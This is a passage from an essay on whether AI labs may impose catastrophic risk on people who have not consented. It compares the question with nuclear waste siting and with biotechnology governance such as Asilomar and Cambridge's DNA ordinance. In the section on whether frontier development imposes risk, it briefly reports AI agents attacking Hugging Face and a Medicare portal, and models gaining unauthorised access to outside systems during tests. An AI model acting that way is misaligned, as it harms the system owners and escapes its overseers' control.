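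Hansson discusses when averages predict what will happen. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because the number of accidents is large. No such averaging happens with a nuclear war or the loss of a city. Fraud committed with chatbots resembles the road deaths, while the AI catastrophes that worry people most resemble the nuclear war. Hayenhjelm and Wolff likewise found that contractualists had particular trouble with new risks on a mass scale, such as climate change.

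### Starr's factor of a thousand

The first premise assumes that consent makes an important difference. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure that difference. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated dollar benefit of voluntary activities such as hunting and skiing, and of involuntary exposures such as electric power generation. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk when it was voluntary. For example, if climbers accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death each year, an imposed risk with the same benefit would have to stay below one in a million to be accepted.

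Starr inferred what people accept from the risks they were already living with. This inference is weak for involuntary risks, because the people exposed may have had no way to object. A low death rate from power stations might reflect engineering or regulation as much as anyone's preferences. Psychologists instead asked people directly, using questionnaires and statistical analysis to measure how risky people think things are and why. The Pump Handle (2013), a public health blog, describes this "psychometric" approach as largely a reply to Starr.

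A 1980 study by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that the risks people saw as involuntary often had other unwelcome qualities, such as the potential to kill many people at once. According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog summary of their work, Starr's view of involuntary risk may therefore need revising, because he may have mistaken an aversion to those qualities for an aversion to involuntariness. *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, by Placani and Broadhead, lists other factors that affect how people see a risk, including fear, familiarity and whether they can control it.

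The factor of a thousand is therefore not a reliable guide to policy. But this barely weakens the first premise, because that premise is about what people owe one another. Hansson distinguishes the risks people accept from those that are acceptable, and a population could tolerate an imposed risk that still wronged it. The psychologists' results also give the labs little support, since a catastrophe caused by AI would be frightening, unfamiliar and beyond most people's control.

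### Whether frontier development imposes such a risk

Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from the labs. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Platformer, *Sam Altman's second thoughts*). In September 2026, Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Smaller harms have already happened, including OpenAI's attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Anthropic also found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

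The incidents and the Delphi panel's estimates of catastrophic harm are evidence of risk that doesn't depend on the chief executives' warnings. A sceptic could argue that those warnings are partly advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and that is a fair reason not to rely on them alone.

A more serious objection is that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so it may be too speculative to count as something the labs impose on people. If any imaginable disaster counted, the paralysis problem would return, because someone could imagine a catastrophe for every activity. Hansson partly answers this objection by arguing that it would be irrational, and perhaps immoral, to ignore all evidence of danger that falls short of scientific proof. He adds that for people who aren't experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may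 be a large part of the risk. But there still has to be some evidence. The evidence is now strong for the risk of AI systems breaking into other people's computers. The evidence for the risk of human extinction is weaker, consisting mainly of expert judgement and arguments about what more capable systems might do, although a harm so large needs much less evidence to be worth worrying about.

A lab can wrong people by exposing them to the risk of a catastrophe even if the catastrophe never comes, because whether it acted wrongly depends on what it could have known when it decided. Hansson considers an engineer who knows that a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing when a heavy transport crosses it, and decides not to reinforce it. The bridge holds, but hardly anyone would say that this made her decision right.

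The second premise therefore seems true, though the size of the largest risk is unknown. It also doesn't apply equally to everyone. Somebody who uses a chatbot has agreed to some of its risks, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to whatever the lab trains next.

### The labs' case for accepting some harm

In October 2026, Politico asked Altman how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he answered that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for the sake of people's agency. He said he wouldn't give up the technology in exchange for a world without scams, hacks or misuse, because people would do "orders of magnitude" more good with it than bad. But he also said the world should accept only "bounded risks" that "we understand", and should refuse catastrophic ones.

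*Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman also argued against the view, held by some people, that AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains. He said he understood the view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* reports that he raised a similar worry in another interview, that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say.

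The argument from benefits works well for harms like scams. Most people who might lose money to a scammer can use the same technology themselves, or may gain from research done with it, which resembles Hansson's system of exchanged risks. Nobody could reasonably demand zero scams, any more than zero road deaths. But the victims would have a strong claim to compensation, and people like Jeb, who are exposed but get little in return, could fairly complain about the terms.

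Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that an ethics of risk has to respect the rights of people who impose risks as well as those of the people exposed. A rule that forbade anything dangerous would leave people able to do very little. But freedom to use AI doesn't include freedom to expose others to risk without limit, and people can be free to use existing models without a lab being free to train a more capable one. There are also options between unrestricted development and control by a single lab. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a regulator modelled on the American aviation regulator, which could block or reverse a release. Anthropic told Politico that its proposed rules would apply only to frontier models. Altman also supports some restraint. He backed Amodei's call in September to slow down, and OpenAI has supported a Californian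 law that requires labs to publish plans for mitigating catastrophic risks.

The labs' hardest argument to answer is that delay could also lead to deaths. If AI would help find a cure, someone who dies waiting for it loses as much as someone killed in an AI accident, and has as strong an objection to delay. This makes the labs' case closer to the ambulance than to the airliner. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year's delay would lead to a million deaths, and that the catastrophe it might prevent would kill all eight billion people. In expected deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. If the delay led to ten million deaths, the reduction would have to exceed one in 800.

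Those reductions are small compared with the percentages in the Delphi study, so the harm from delay doesn't obviously favour speed. But the patients could also die for no benefit, for example if nobody used the extra time to make the models safer. The argument for delay therefore depends on evidence that the time would reduce the risk, and the argument for speed depends on evidence that waiting would lead to deaths that existing models couldn't prevent, but neither side has produced good figures.

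The third premise is therefore too sweeping. The labs have a reasonable justification for imposing ordinary, limited risks, provided that the benefits are widely shared and victims can recover their losses. Altman offers no justification for imposing catastrophic risks, because he agrees that people shouldn't accept them. His position is close to a principle that Hayenhjelm defends in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair.

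People still dispute whether frontier development stays within the limits Altman set. OpenAI didn't at first recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face, which makes it hard to believe that the company understood the risk it was taking. The attack was not a catastrophe, and a lab might learn enough from such failures to bound the next model's risks. Until OpenAI can show that it has done so, Altman's own condition gives people outside the company a reason to refuse the risk.

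## Consent and compensation: evidence from nuclear waste siting

People who live near a proposed nuclear waste repository have sometimes had a chance to refuse it before construction, which people outside the AI labs have not had. A repository is a set of tunnels, usually deep underground, meant to keep radioactive waste away from living things for hundreds of years, or for hundreds of thousands in the case of spent reactor fuel. One district takes the waste from electricity that the whole country has used. Waste companies and governments have tried to win over such districts with votes, vetoes and money. Some residents did come to accept a repository, which contradicts Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito's claim that residents can never come to accept a hazard of this kind. It is less clear whether money helped.

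### The offer that halved support

In early 1993, Nagra, the company that Swiss waste producers set up to dispose of their radioactive waste, was close to choosing a repository site under Mount Wellenberg in the canton of Nidwalden. The host community would be Wolfenschiessen, a farming village of about 2,100 people. The economists Bruno Frey, Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Reiner Eichenberger arranged interviews with 305 residents and reported in *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (1996) that 50.8% said they would accept the repository in their community.

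The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament would compensate every resident of the host community. Some were offered $2,175 a year each, others $4,350 or $6,525. Support fell to 24.6%, and the size of the offer made no noticeable difference. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, to as much as $8,700, only one person changed their mind. Of those who turned the money down, 83.2% said they could not be bribed.

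The economists called this the bribe effect: people who might have taken the waste as a public duty thought it wrong to take it for cash. It belongs to a wider phenomenon known as crowding out, in which a payment weakens the public spirit that was already moving people to act. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, set out a small model of it, based on Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's. A resident chooses how strongly to support a project, *s*, so as to maximise

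*u*(*s*) = *p*(*s*)(*b* − *e* + *r*) + *m*(*s*, *r*) − *c*(*s*)

Here *p* is the chance that the project goes ahead, *b* is what the resident gains from it, *e* is the harm to her and *r* is the payment. The term *m* stands for the satisfaction of doing one's part, and *c* for the trouble of voting or campaigning. Without a payment, *e* is usually larger than *b*, so the standard advice is to raise *r* until the bracket turns positive. But in this model, the effect of a higher payment on support has the same sign as

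*pₛ* + *mₛᵣ*

The first term is how much a little more support raises the project's chances, and it is always positive. The second is how much payment changes the satisfaction of giving that support. If payment doesn't affect public spirit, the second term is zero and paying people increases support. If payment reduces the satisfaction enough, the sum is negative and paying people reduces support. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

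The Swiss survey is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, mainly because everyone answered both questions in the same order. No comparison group heard the question twice without the money, so the drop in support could have come from the payment or from being made to think again. Respondents might also have taken an offer of $6,525 a year as a sign that the facility was dangerous. Some might have told the interviewer they couldn't be bribed because it sounded better than admitting they wanted more money, although the failure of the higher offers counts against much holding out. The economists found a similar fall elsewhere, in a second survey of 206 residents, where support dropped from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). But that survey also can't rule out the effect of being made to think again.

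### The village accepts and the canton refuses

A year later the villagers got a real offer. Under an agreement of May 1994, Wolfenschiessen would receive 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for forty years, according to Berclaz, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a chronicle of Swiss politics. In June, the residents voted for it. The 1996 paper gives the majority as three-fifths in one place and two-thirds in another. The developer's account, *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, reports 63% in favour of hosting the company that would build and run the repository and 70% in favour of the necessary zoning change.

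The survey had found 24.6% in favour with payment, but in the vote 63% were in favour. The title of the economists' paper alludes to Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Visit*, in which a town indignantly refuses a rich woman's offer for the life of one of its citizens and later takes the money. The vote in Wolfenschiessen can be read more kindly. The money went to the municipality instead of to each resident, and it came to about 1,700 francs a head, less than the smallest sum in the survey, so greed is a poor explanation. The village also became a member of the operating company, which gave it a part in later decisions. In Luhmann's terms, the villagers who voted yes turned some of a danger into a risk of their own. It was still a danger to the 37% who voted no, and their neighbours were now among those who had chosen it.

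The village could not decide alone, because opponents had won the canton's voters the right to approve or reject any concession to use the ground under the mountain.

| Vote | In favour in the village | In favour in the canton |
|---|---|---|
| June 1994: hosting the operating company | 63% | No vote |
| June 1995: the repository | 55.3% | 47.5% |
| September 2002: an exploratory tunnel only | 55.6% | 42.5% |
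| February 2011: advisory vote on storing waste at Wellenberg | Counted with the canton | 20.3% |

The canton's electricity company was also offered free power worth about 3.5 million francs a year, the same as the village's payment. But spread over the canton's some 40,000 people, that is less than 90 francs each.

After the first defeat, the developer looked for the reasons. *Developments in the Swiss Radioactive Waste Disposal Programme* (Fritschi, Kowalski and Zuidema, 2000), written by employees of Nagra and the operating company, cites an opinion poll in which 65.5% of voters would have agreed to an exploratory tunnel alone and 61% would have approved a repository from which the waste could be retrieved. People had disliked the plan to fill in the caverns as the waste arrived, because it gave them a feeling of "loss of control". Nagra revised its plan to ask for the tunnel alone and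 to make the waste retrievable. It also extended the compensation to every municipality in the canton and to Engelberg, a neighbouring resort in the canton of Obwalden, and the canton appointed experts of differing views to advise it. The new plan got 42.5% of the vote, 23 points below the poll's figure for the tunnel alone. Answers to hypothetical questions about Wellenberg had now been badly wrong in both directions, which is a reason to be careful with every survey in this field.

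*Technical safety vs. public involvement?* (2010), a case study of the two votes, draws on a survey of 532 people in the canton. Only 6% of those who had voted no in 1995 voted yes in 2002, and 3% of yes voters switched to no. Many people saw the second vote as an affront because they had already given their answer. The neighbouring village of Dallenwil would have had the lorries and the noise, but Nagra had concentrated its talks and its money on Wolfenschiessen, and Dallenwil's residents felt unfairly treated. When the compensation reached them too, 62.9% still voted no. Engelberg, where people feared for tourism, had no vote.

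Nagra's staff more or less saw the opposition as selfish neighbours blocking a sound project. Fritschi and colleagues asked whether Switzerland should abandon a suitable site "for purely political reasons". But in January 2015, Nagra itself proposed to stop investigating Wellenberg, according to the Canton of Obwalden's press release *Rückstellungsvorschlag des Wellenbergs wird begrüsst* (2015). The two cantonal governments took the proposal as support for their view that the geology was unsuitable. The opponents' 1995 argument that the developer had picked the site more for political than scientific reasons looks less unreasonable now than it did then.

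### Randomised experiments

Simora and colleagues avoided the main flaw of the Swiss survey by asking different people different questions. They asked 6,568 German households, randomly divided into three groups, how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on a new overhead power line in their neighbourhood. The first group heard nothing about compensation, and 66.8% supported the line. The second group learned that the community would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year per household, to spend on nature conservation as German law requires. In that group 65.5% supported the line, which was not a statistically significant difference from the first. The third group was offered the same sums as personal payments, and 62.6% supported the line.

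That is a fall of about four points, compared with 26 in the Swiss survey. It was statistically significant for the two smaller payments but not for €500. It also disappeared when the researchers left out people in cities, who are unlikely ever to have a power line built near them, so the evidence for a bribe effect came partly from people with little reason to think hard about the question. The published version, *Do financial incentives increase the acceptance of power lines?* (Simora, Frondel and Vance, 2020), says only that personal payments "may have a negative effect". The more reliable finding is that none of the payments clearly raised support.

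The researchers also asked people who had voted no after being offered money why they had done so. Only 10% called the offer too low. About 37% had taken it as a sign that something was wrong with the project, and more than half did not want the landscape spoiled at any of these prices. The 37% figure matters for interpreting Wolfenschiessen because it suggests that a payment can put people off by making them suspicious, even if it doesn't offend their public spirit.

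A more recent experiment points the other way. In *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2024) used a randomised choice experiment to evaluate a local referendum combined with economic incentives for the local population. They concluded that this combination "potentially solves" the problem of local opposition to nuclear waste. In a working paper two years earlier, Bonev and colleagues had reported that the prospect of a repository nearby made people less willing to accept nuclear power. They interpreted this as free-riding, wanting the electricity without the burden, and found that incentives reduced it.

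Being able to vote on a project doesn't seem enough to explain why payment helps in some cases and not others. People who can refuse a project may see money as part of a bargain rather than a payment to keep quiet, which fits the village vote of 1994. But Simora and colleagues' respondents were also voting in a referendum, though an imaginary one, and payment didn't help there. People's initial attitudes may matter more. Two-thirds of the Germans already supported the power line as part of a popular move to renewable energy, so a payment had plenty of goodwill to damage and fewer opponents to convert. There is less public spirit to crowd out where people begin as free-riders. The experiments also measured somewhat different things, since accepting nuclear power in general is easier than accepting a pylon behind the house. Choosing between these explanations would require an experiment that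 changed one factor at a time.

Whether people consider payment decent may depend on what it is for. In gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, a 2023 Swiss survey, 71% agreed that the host region should get a reward as long as it is not excessive, and 60% thought the region deserved the solidarity of the whole country. Most of those people would contribute to the reward rather than receive it, which makes it easier for them to approve. Still, a payment made to thank a region for a service is less likely to look like a bribe than one offered while the region is deciding.

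### Who could refuse

Early searches for repository sites considered only geology and engineering and overlooked how residents would react, according to a UK government literature review on working with communities. In Belgium, for example, the waste agency published a list in 1994 of 98 technically promising zones for low-level waste, and every municipality concerned said no. Several countries later adopted consent-based siting, in which the developer looks for communities willing to consider a repository, pays for them to study it, and lets them withdraw until late in the process.

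The United States did nearly the opposite with Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert. A 1982 law set up a search for sites, but in 1987 Congress dropped the rival candidates in Texas and Washington state and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain. Nevada had no nuclear power stations. Its governor vetoed the site in 2002, but Congress overrode him, which took only a simple majority in each house. The law also offered the state $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once spent fuel arrived, if it gave up its right to object. Nevada never took the money. It fought the project in the courts and in Washington, where one of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress then stopped paying for the work, after the government had spent more than $10 billion. The law still names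 Yucca Mountain, but nobody is building there, and as of late 2026 the United States has no repository for the spent fuel from its power stations.

Swedish municipalities have a much stronger veto, though the government can override it for nuclear waste if no other suitable site has a willing host. It has never done so. When residents of Storuman and Malå, in the north, voted against further studies in the 1990s, the waste company SKB left. It went on to investigate Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which were still willing and whose politicians promised to keep asking questions until they got clear answers. A fund fed by a fee on nuclear electricity paid for the municipalities' own experts and, from the mid-2000s, for environmental groups that opposed the plan. These groups argued that the copper canisters might corrode, and in 2018 a court advised the government not to approve the repository until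 SKB had dealt with the question. SKB supplied more evidence, Östhammar's council voted yes in 2020, and the government approved the project in 2022.

Sweden's approach to compensation was also unusual. Before SKB chose between the two finalist municipalities, they agreed with the nuclear industry on a development package of up to 2 billion kronor. Three-quarters would go to the municipality that did not get the repository, since the other would get the jobs. The package was hard to call a bribe because the municipality that took the waste would receive less money than the one that didn't.

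Finland gave its municipalities an absolute veto but did less to fund critics. The council of Eurajoki, which already had the Olkiluoto nuclear power station, voted 20 to 7 for the repository in January 2000. The waste company Posiva had agreed to rent an old manor house from the municipality and to help finance a home for the elderly. In Belgium, after the failure of 1994, the waste agency paid for partnerships of residents, councillors and local associations, which could hire experts and redesign the repository. The partnerships in Dessel and Mol produced designs that their councils accepted with conditions, and the government chose Dessel in 2006.

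Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization began its search by inviting communities to volunteer, and 22 did. In November 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario with two hosts, the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation and the township of Ignace. About 77% of voters in Ignace were in favour, and the township stands to receive about 170 million Canadian dollars over roughly eighty years. Wabigoon Lake described its own vote as agreement to further study of the site, and it keeps its own approval process. Even with volunteers, there is a dispute over who counts as a host. Ignace is roughly forty kilometres from the site, and Eagle Lake First Nation went to court because it regards the land as its territory and had not been accepted as a host.

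| Site | Who could refuse | Nuclear facilities there already | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, United States | The state, but Congress could override it | A nuclear weapons test site next door | Not built; work stopped after 2010 |
| Forsmark, in Östhammar, Sweden | The municipality, with an exception nobody has used | Power station | Construction began in January 2025 |
| Olkiluoto, in Eurajoki, Finland | The municipality | Power station | Built; Posiva applied for an operating licence in 2021 and has run trials without radioactive fuel |
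| Dessel, Belgium (low-level waste) | The municipality, in practice | Fuel and waste plants | Licensed in 2023; construction followed |
| Wabigoon Lake and Ignace, Canada | Both hosts | None | Chosen in November 2024; years from construction |

The pattern favours the veto, but Switzerland complicates it. After the second defeat at Wellenberg, a new nuclear law removed the cantons' veto, so the 2011 vote was only advisory. Nagra then compared regions mainly on their geology. Regional assemblies could ask questions and make proposals but could not refuse a site. In 2022 Nagra chose Nördlich Lägern, near the German border, and it applied for a licence in November 2024. Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland* reports that suggestions from opponents in a local observers' group there have often been adopted. One member trusts Nagra, "but not 100%". *Safety and participation*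 (Emmenegger 2026) describes Swiss citizens who have challenged the division between technical and social questions, which determines what participants may discuss. So a country can reach a licence application without a local veto if residents have some influence and the reasons for the choice look technical. But parliament still has to approve the site, and Swiss voters could call a national referendum on it, so the plan could still fail, as Wellenberg did after experts had approved it at a comparable stage.

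### Reactor towns

Existing ties to the nuclear industry may also explain the successes. Östhammar, Eurajoki and Dessel all had nuclear facilities before anyone asked them to take a repository. Many families there earned their wages from the industry, and people who disliked it had had decades to move away. Some of the waste was already in temporary stores nearby, so a repository may even reduce the danger. The Swedish refusals fit this explanation, since they came from northern municipalities without reactors. The explanation also makes the towns' consent seem less free, because a town that depends on one employer has much to lose by refusing it.

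Familiarity with nuclear plants probably explains a good deal of the Nordic success, but not all of it. Neither Canadian host has a nuclear plant. South Bruce, the other Canadian finalist, is near one of the largest nuclear power stations in the world, and only 51.2% of its voters were in favour. In 2020 the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes that power station, voted overwhelmingly against a separate repository beside it for less radioactive waste. The owner had promised not to build without the Nation's support and gave up the plan. Carlsbad in New Mexico, a potash-mining town, welcomed the repository for American military waste that opened in 1999. Wolfenschiessen had no reactor either, but *Technical safety vs. public involvement?* notes that it had low tax revenue and the highest tax rate in its canton. Poverty may explain as much as familiarity does, and either explanation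 makes it harder to treat a yes vote as proof of fairness.

Officials in Nye County, Nevada, where Yucca Mountain lies, have often supported the project while the state fought it. Similarly, Wolfenschiessen accepted a repository that its canton, Nidwalden, rejected. The reactor theory doesn't account for this pattern, in which the place that would get the jobs and most of the money supported the project, while the larger area around it, which would get the traffic, the bad reputation and a small share of the benefits, opposed it.

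Vetoes also work partly by selection, since the developer asks many places and settles on one that agrees. SKB never persuaded Malå and went elsewhere. The record therefore shows that a right to refuse helps a developer find willing hosts. It gives much less support to the idea that this right makes unwilling people willing. Nidwalden is evidence against that idea, because voters there had the right to refuse and their position hardly changed in seven years.

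### A model release has no host

Selection depends on having somewhere else to put the project. If a town refuses a waste project, the company can take it to another town, and the first town is free of it. A lab can't release a model in a willing place without affecting unwilling ones. A government can forbid the lab to sell the model to its citizens, but they will still receive fraudulent messages that someone abroad wrote with it. Even if Australia had banned every OpenAI product in May 2026, the agent could still have reached the Medicare portal in June, because it came in through the internet. Neighbours can sometimes stop a data centre, but the lab can then train the same model in another county.

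If everyone exposed to a model had a veto, Hansson's deadlock would recur on a world scale. Some people would therefore have to consent on behalf of others, and Wellenberg shows how much depends on who they are and how many people they consent for. In June 1995 the project had a majority in the village but not in the canton, and Engelberg was not counted. A lab that cites its hundreds of millions of users as evidence of public consent is counting only the people who get the most from the product, as Nagra did when it concentrated on Wolfenschiessen. The people exposed to what those users do with it are in the same position as residents of Dallenwil or Engelberg.

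The speed of AI development is another obstacle. Sweden took more than thirty years to get from the first local studies to the start of construction, and the waste could stay in storage in the meantime. A frontier model is out of date within a year or so. Nobody could hold a vote on each model, so people could consent only to general rules for training and release. That consent would be weaker than Östhammar's, because its council voted on one design at one site after seeing the evidence about the canisters.

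Payment is no easier to apply to AI. Paying eight billion people the smallest sum offered in the Swiss survey would cost about $17 trillion a year. A lab could offer much less, or it could pay only the people most exposed, though it would first have to identify them. Because the people offered money couldn't refuse the model, they would also have some reason to see the offer as a bribe or a warning.

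Some of what worked in Sweden, however, did not depend on drawing a boundary around a host community. A fee on the industry paid for critics whom the industry did not choose, and a court delayed the project because of their objections. Governments could arrange the same for AI. Nidwalden voters disliked sealing the caverns too early, and publishing a model's weights raises much the same concern because it is irreversible from the first day. The developer at Wellenberg made its plan reversible only after losing a vote, and by then most opponents had stopped listening.

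## Benefit and choice: evidence from biotechnology

The products of biotechnology, like AI models, can multiply and travel, unlike a nuclear repository. The people exposed to them have had very different powers to refuse. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, could vote down genetic experiments in their city. European shoppers had no vote on genetically modified crops, but they could refuse to buy the food. People who live where engineered mosquitoes are flying can do neither, so researchers seek agreement before releasing the insects.

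### The guest list at Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague pointed out that the virus could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells, and Berg gave up the experiment. In 1974 he and other scientists called for a voluntary halt to two types of work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria resistance genes they did not already have, and linking animal virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange.

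In February 1975 the scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to restart the research. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counted 155 participants, including 21 journalists. The others were mostly people doing the research or planning to do it, or experts on its hazards. They agreed by a show of hands that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the hazard. These included physical precautions, such as sealed rooms, and biological ones, such as using a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous for any containment then available.

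These scientists had stopped their own work before it was known to have hurt anyone, which most industries have not done. They were also among the people most likely to be infected by anything that escaped, as were the technicians who washed the glassware. But neither the technicians nor the neighbours had a say in the decision.

Critics complained about the agenda as well as the guest list. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by calling the technique possibly the most potent for biological warfare, and then ruled the subject out of the discussion. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), one working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use, but the organisers left this out. The Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme using recombinant DNA. Science for the People,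 a left-wing group of scientists, sent a letter demanding public participation. An organiser later said that most people "just read and threw away" the letter. The group did not attend, and one of its members thought the meeting would have been "a set-up" for a lone left-winger among 150 people.

The 1975 Asilomar meeting included a session on ethics and law, but *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that public debate afterwards shifted from whether anyone should alter human beings towards accidental leaks. A narrow agenda probably helped 155 people to agree in four days. *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025) reports that scientists and others produced no joint statement when they met there again for the fiftieth anniversary, this time with biological weapons on the programme. But the people who kept the agenda narrow in 1975 were also deciding which dangers to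 consider, on behalf of everyone who might face the dangers they left out.

### Nine residents and a laboratory

In February 1976 Harvard placed a notice in a local paper's classified pages about renovating laboratory space, without mentioning recombinant DNA. It planned to build a "P3" laboratory, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment, which several Harvard biologists thought unsafe. A weekly newspaper reported the dispute, and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* records that the city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and for a review board.

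The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the panel's members. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutrals because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because it would be hard to find any without a view already and because of the problems created by scientists with "a self interest in experimentation controlling the experimentation". He instead picked nine residents, including a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital board, a public health nurse, a specialist in infectious diseases and a businessman who had once been mayor. Not all of them were neutral. Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that one member, the Tufts University academic Sheldon Krimsky, was close to Science for the People.

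The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and came out unanimously in favour of allowing the research. It added conditions to the national guidelines, and most of them went into the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977):

- P3 experiments had to use an enfeebled strain of bacteria as well as a sealed laboratory.
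- Institutions had to look for escaped organisms, including in their workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses.
- Each institution's safety committee needed a community member with no ties to the institution.
- Experiments more hazardous than these were forbidden in the city.

The council, including Vellucci, passed it 9–0. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board, although Meselson thought the rule on bacterial strains was stricter than necessary.

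So people who could have refused the research agreed to it with conditions, much as Östhammar's council did over nuclear waste. In about a hundred hours, they learned enough to write rules that experts on both sides respected. This counts against the idea that AI is too technical for outsiders to judge, and supports the citizens' assemblies that some people want for it. But the residents considered the same question as the Asilomar conference. Sullivan had asked them only whether the research might harm public health in the city, and the board excluded "philosophical issues". George Church, a geneticist then working on recombinant DNA at Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had "completely ignored" deliberate misuse.

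The rules did disrupt some scientists' work. Some of Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere, and Walter Gilbert took a gene-cloning experiment to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. But Scheffler shows from company documents that the biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and faced 200 unhappy residents. After more opposition in Boston, it settled in Cambridge in 1982. Biogen accepted inspections and fees, but refused to let the city reconsider its whole permit every year.

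Biogen's advisers also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules can't fully explain the growth of what is now the world's densest biotechnology cluster, but they evidently didn't prevent it. The residents' position had changed too, because the city now stood to gain jobs and tax revenue. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, nobody came to object. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company in town.

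Cambridge had this power because the hazard was in a building that the city could inspect and close, and because the people living nearest would be among the first to suffer from a leak. Neither is true of a frontier model. A city that hosts a data centre could negotiate over noise and electricity, but its residents are no more exposed to the model's risks than people in Australia, and have no better claim to approve it.

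### Soya that nobody in the shop could identify

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly. In 1996 the first cargoes of GM soya and maize reached Europe from the United States. The soya tolerated a weedkiller, so a farmer could spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. The maize produced its own insecticide. Growers saved labour and chemicals, and seed companies sold patented seed. Shoppers got much the same food as before, at much the same price. Exporters mixed the GM soya with ordinary soya, and soya goes into many processed foods, so shoppers couldn't tell whether they were eating the GM kind. In Luhmann's terms, the farmer who planted it took a risk in return for a gain, while the shopper faced a danger, bearing any uncertainty with no gain that she could see.

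A purée made from GM tomatoes, however, sold well in two British supermarkets for more than two years after its launch in 1996. It was clearly labelled and came in a larger tin than ordinary purée for the same price. This was a single cheap product in one country, but it suggests that British shoppers were willing to buy GM food when it was labelled and benefited them.

European law already required official approval before anyone could sell a GM product. Industry and the European Commission had hoped this would prevent public opposition, according to *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), but it didn't. The EU approved no new GM products after April 1998, and in June 1999 its environment ministers turned this into a de facto moratorium, without a formal ban. Large food retailers promised to keep GM ingredients out of at least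 their own brands, and manufacturers changed their recipes. The moratorium ended in 2004, after new rules required labels on food in which more than 0.9% of any ingredient was GM. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals unduly.

### Did people object because they knew too little?

Many scientists and officials thought opponents of GM food didn't understand the science, and there is evidence for their view. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, asked people how well they understood GM food and then tested them on science, including genetics. The strongest opponents got the lowest scores and rated their own understanding highest. CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds*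 (2019) reports that more than 2,000 American and European adults were surveyed. The same pattern appeared for gene therapy but not for climate change, so it doesn't accompany every extreme view about science.

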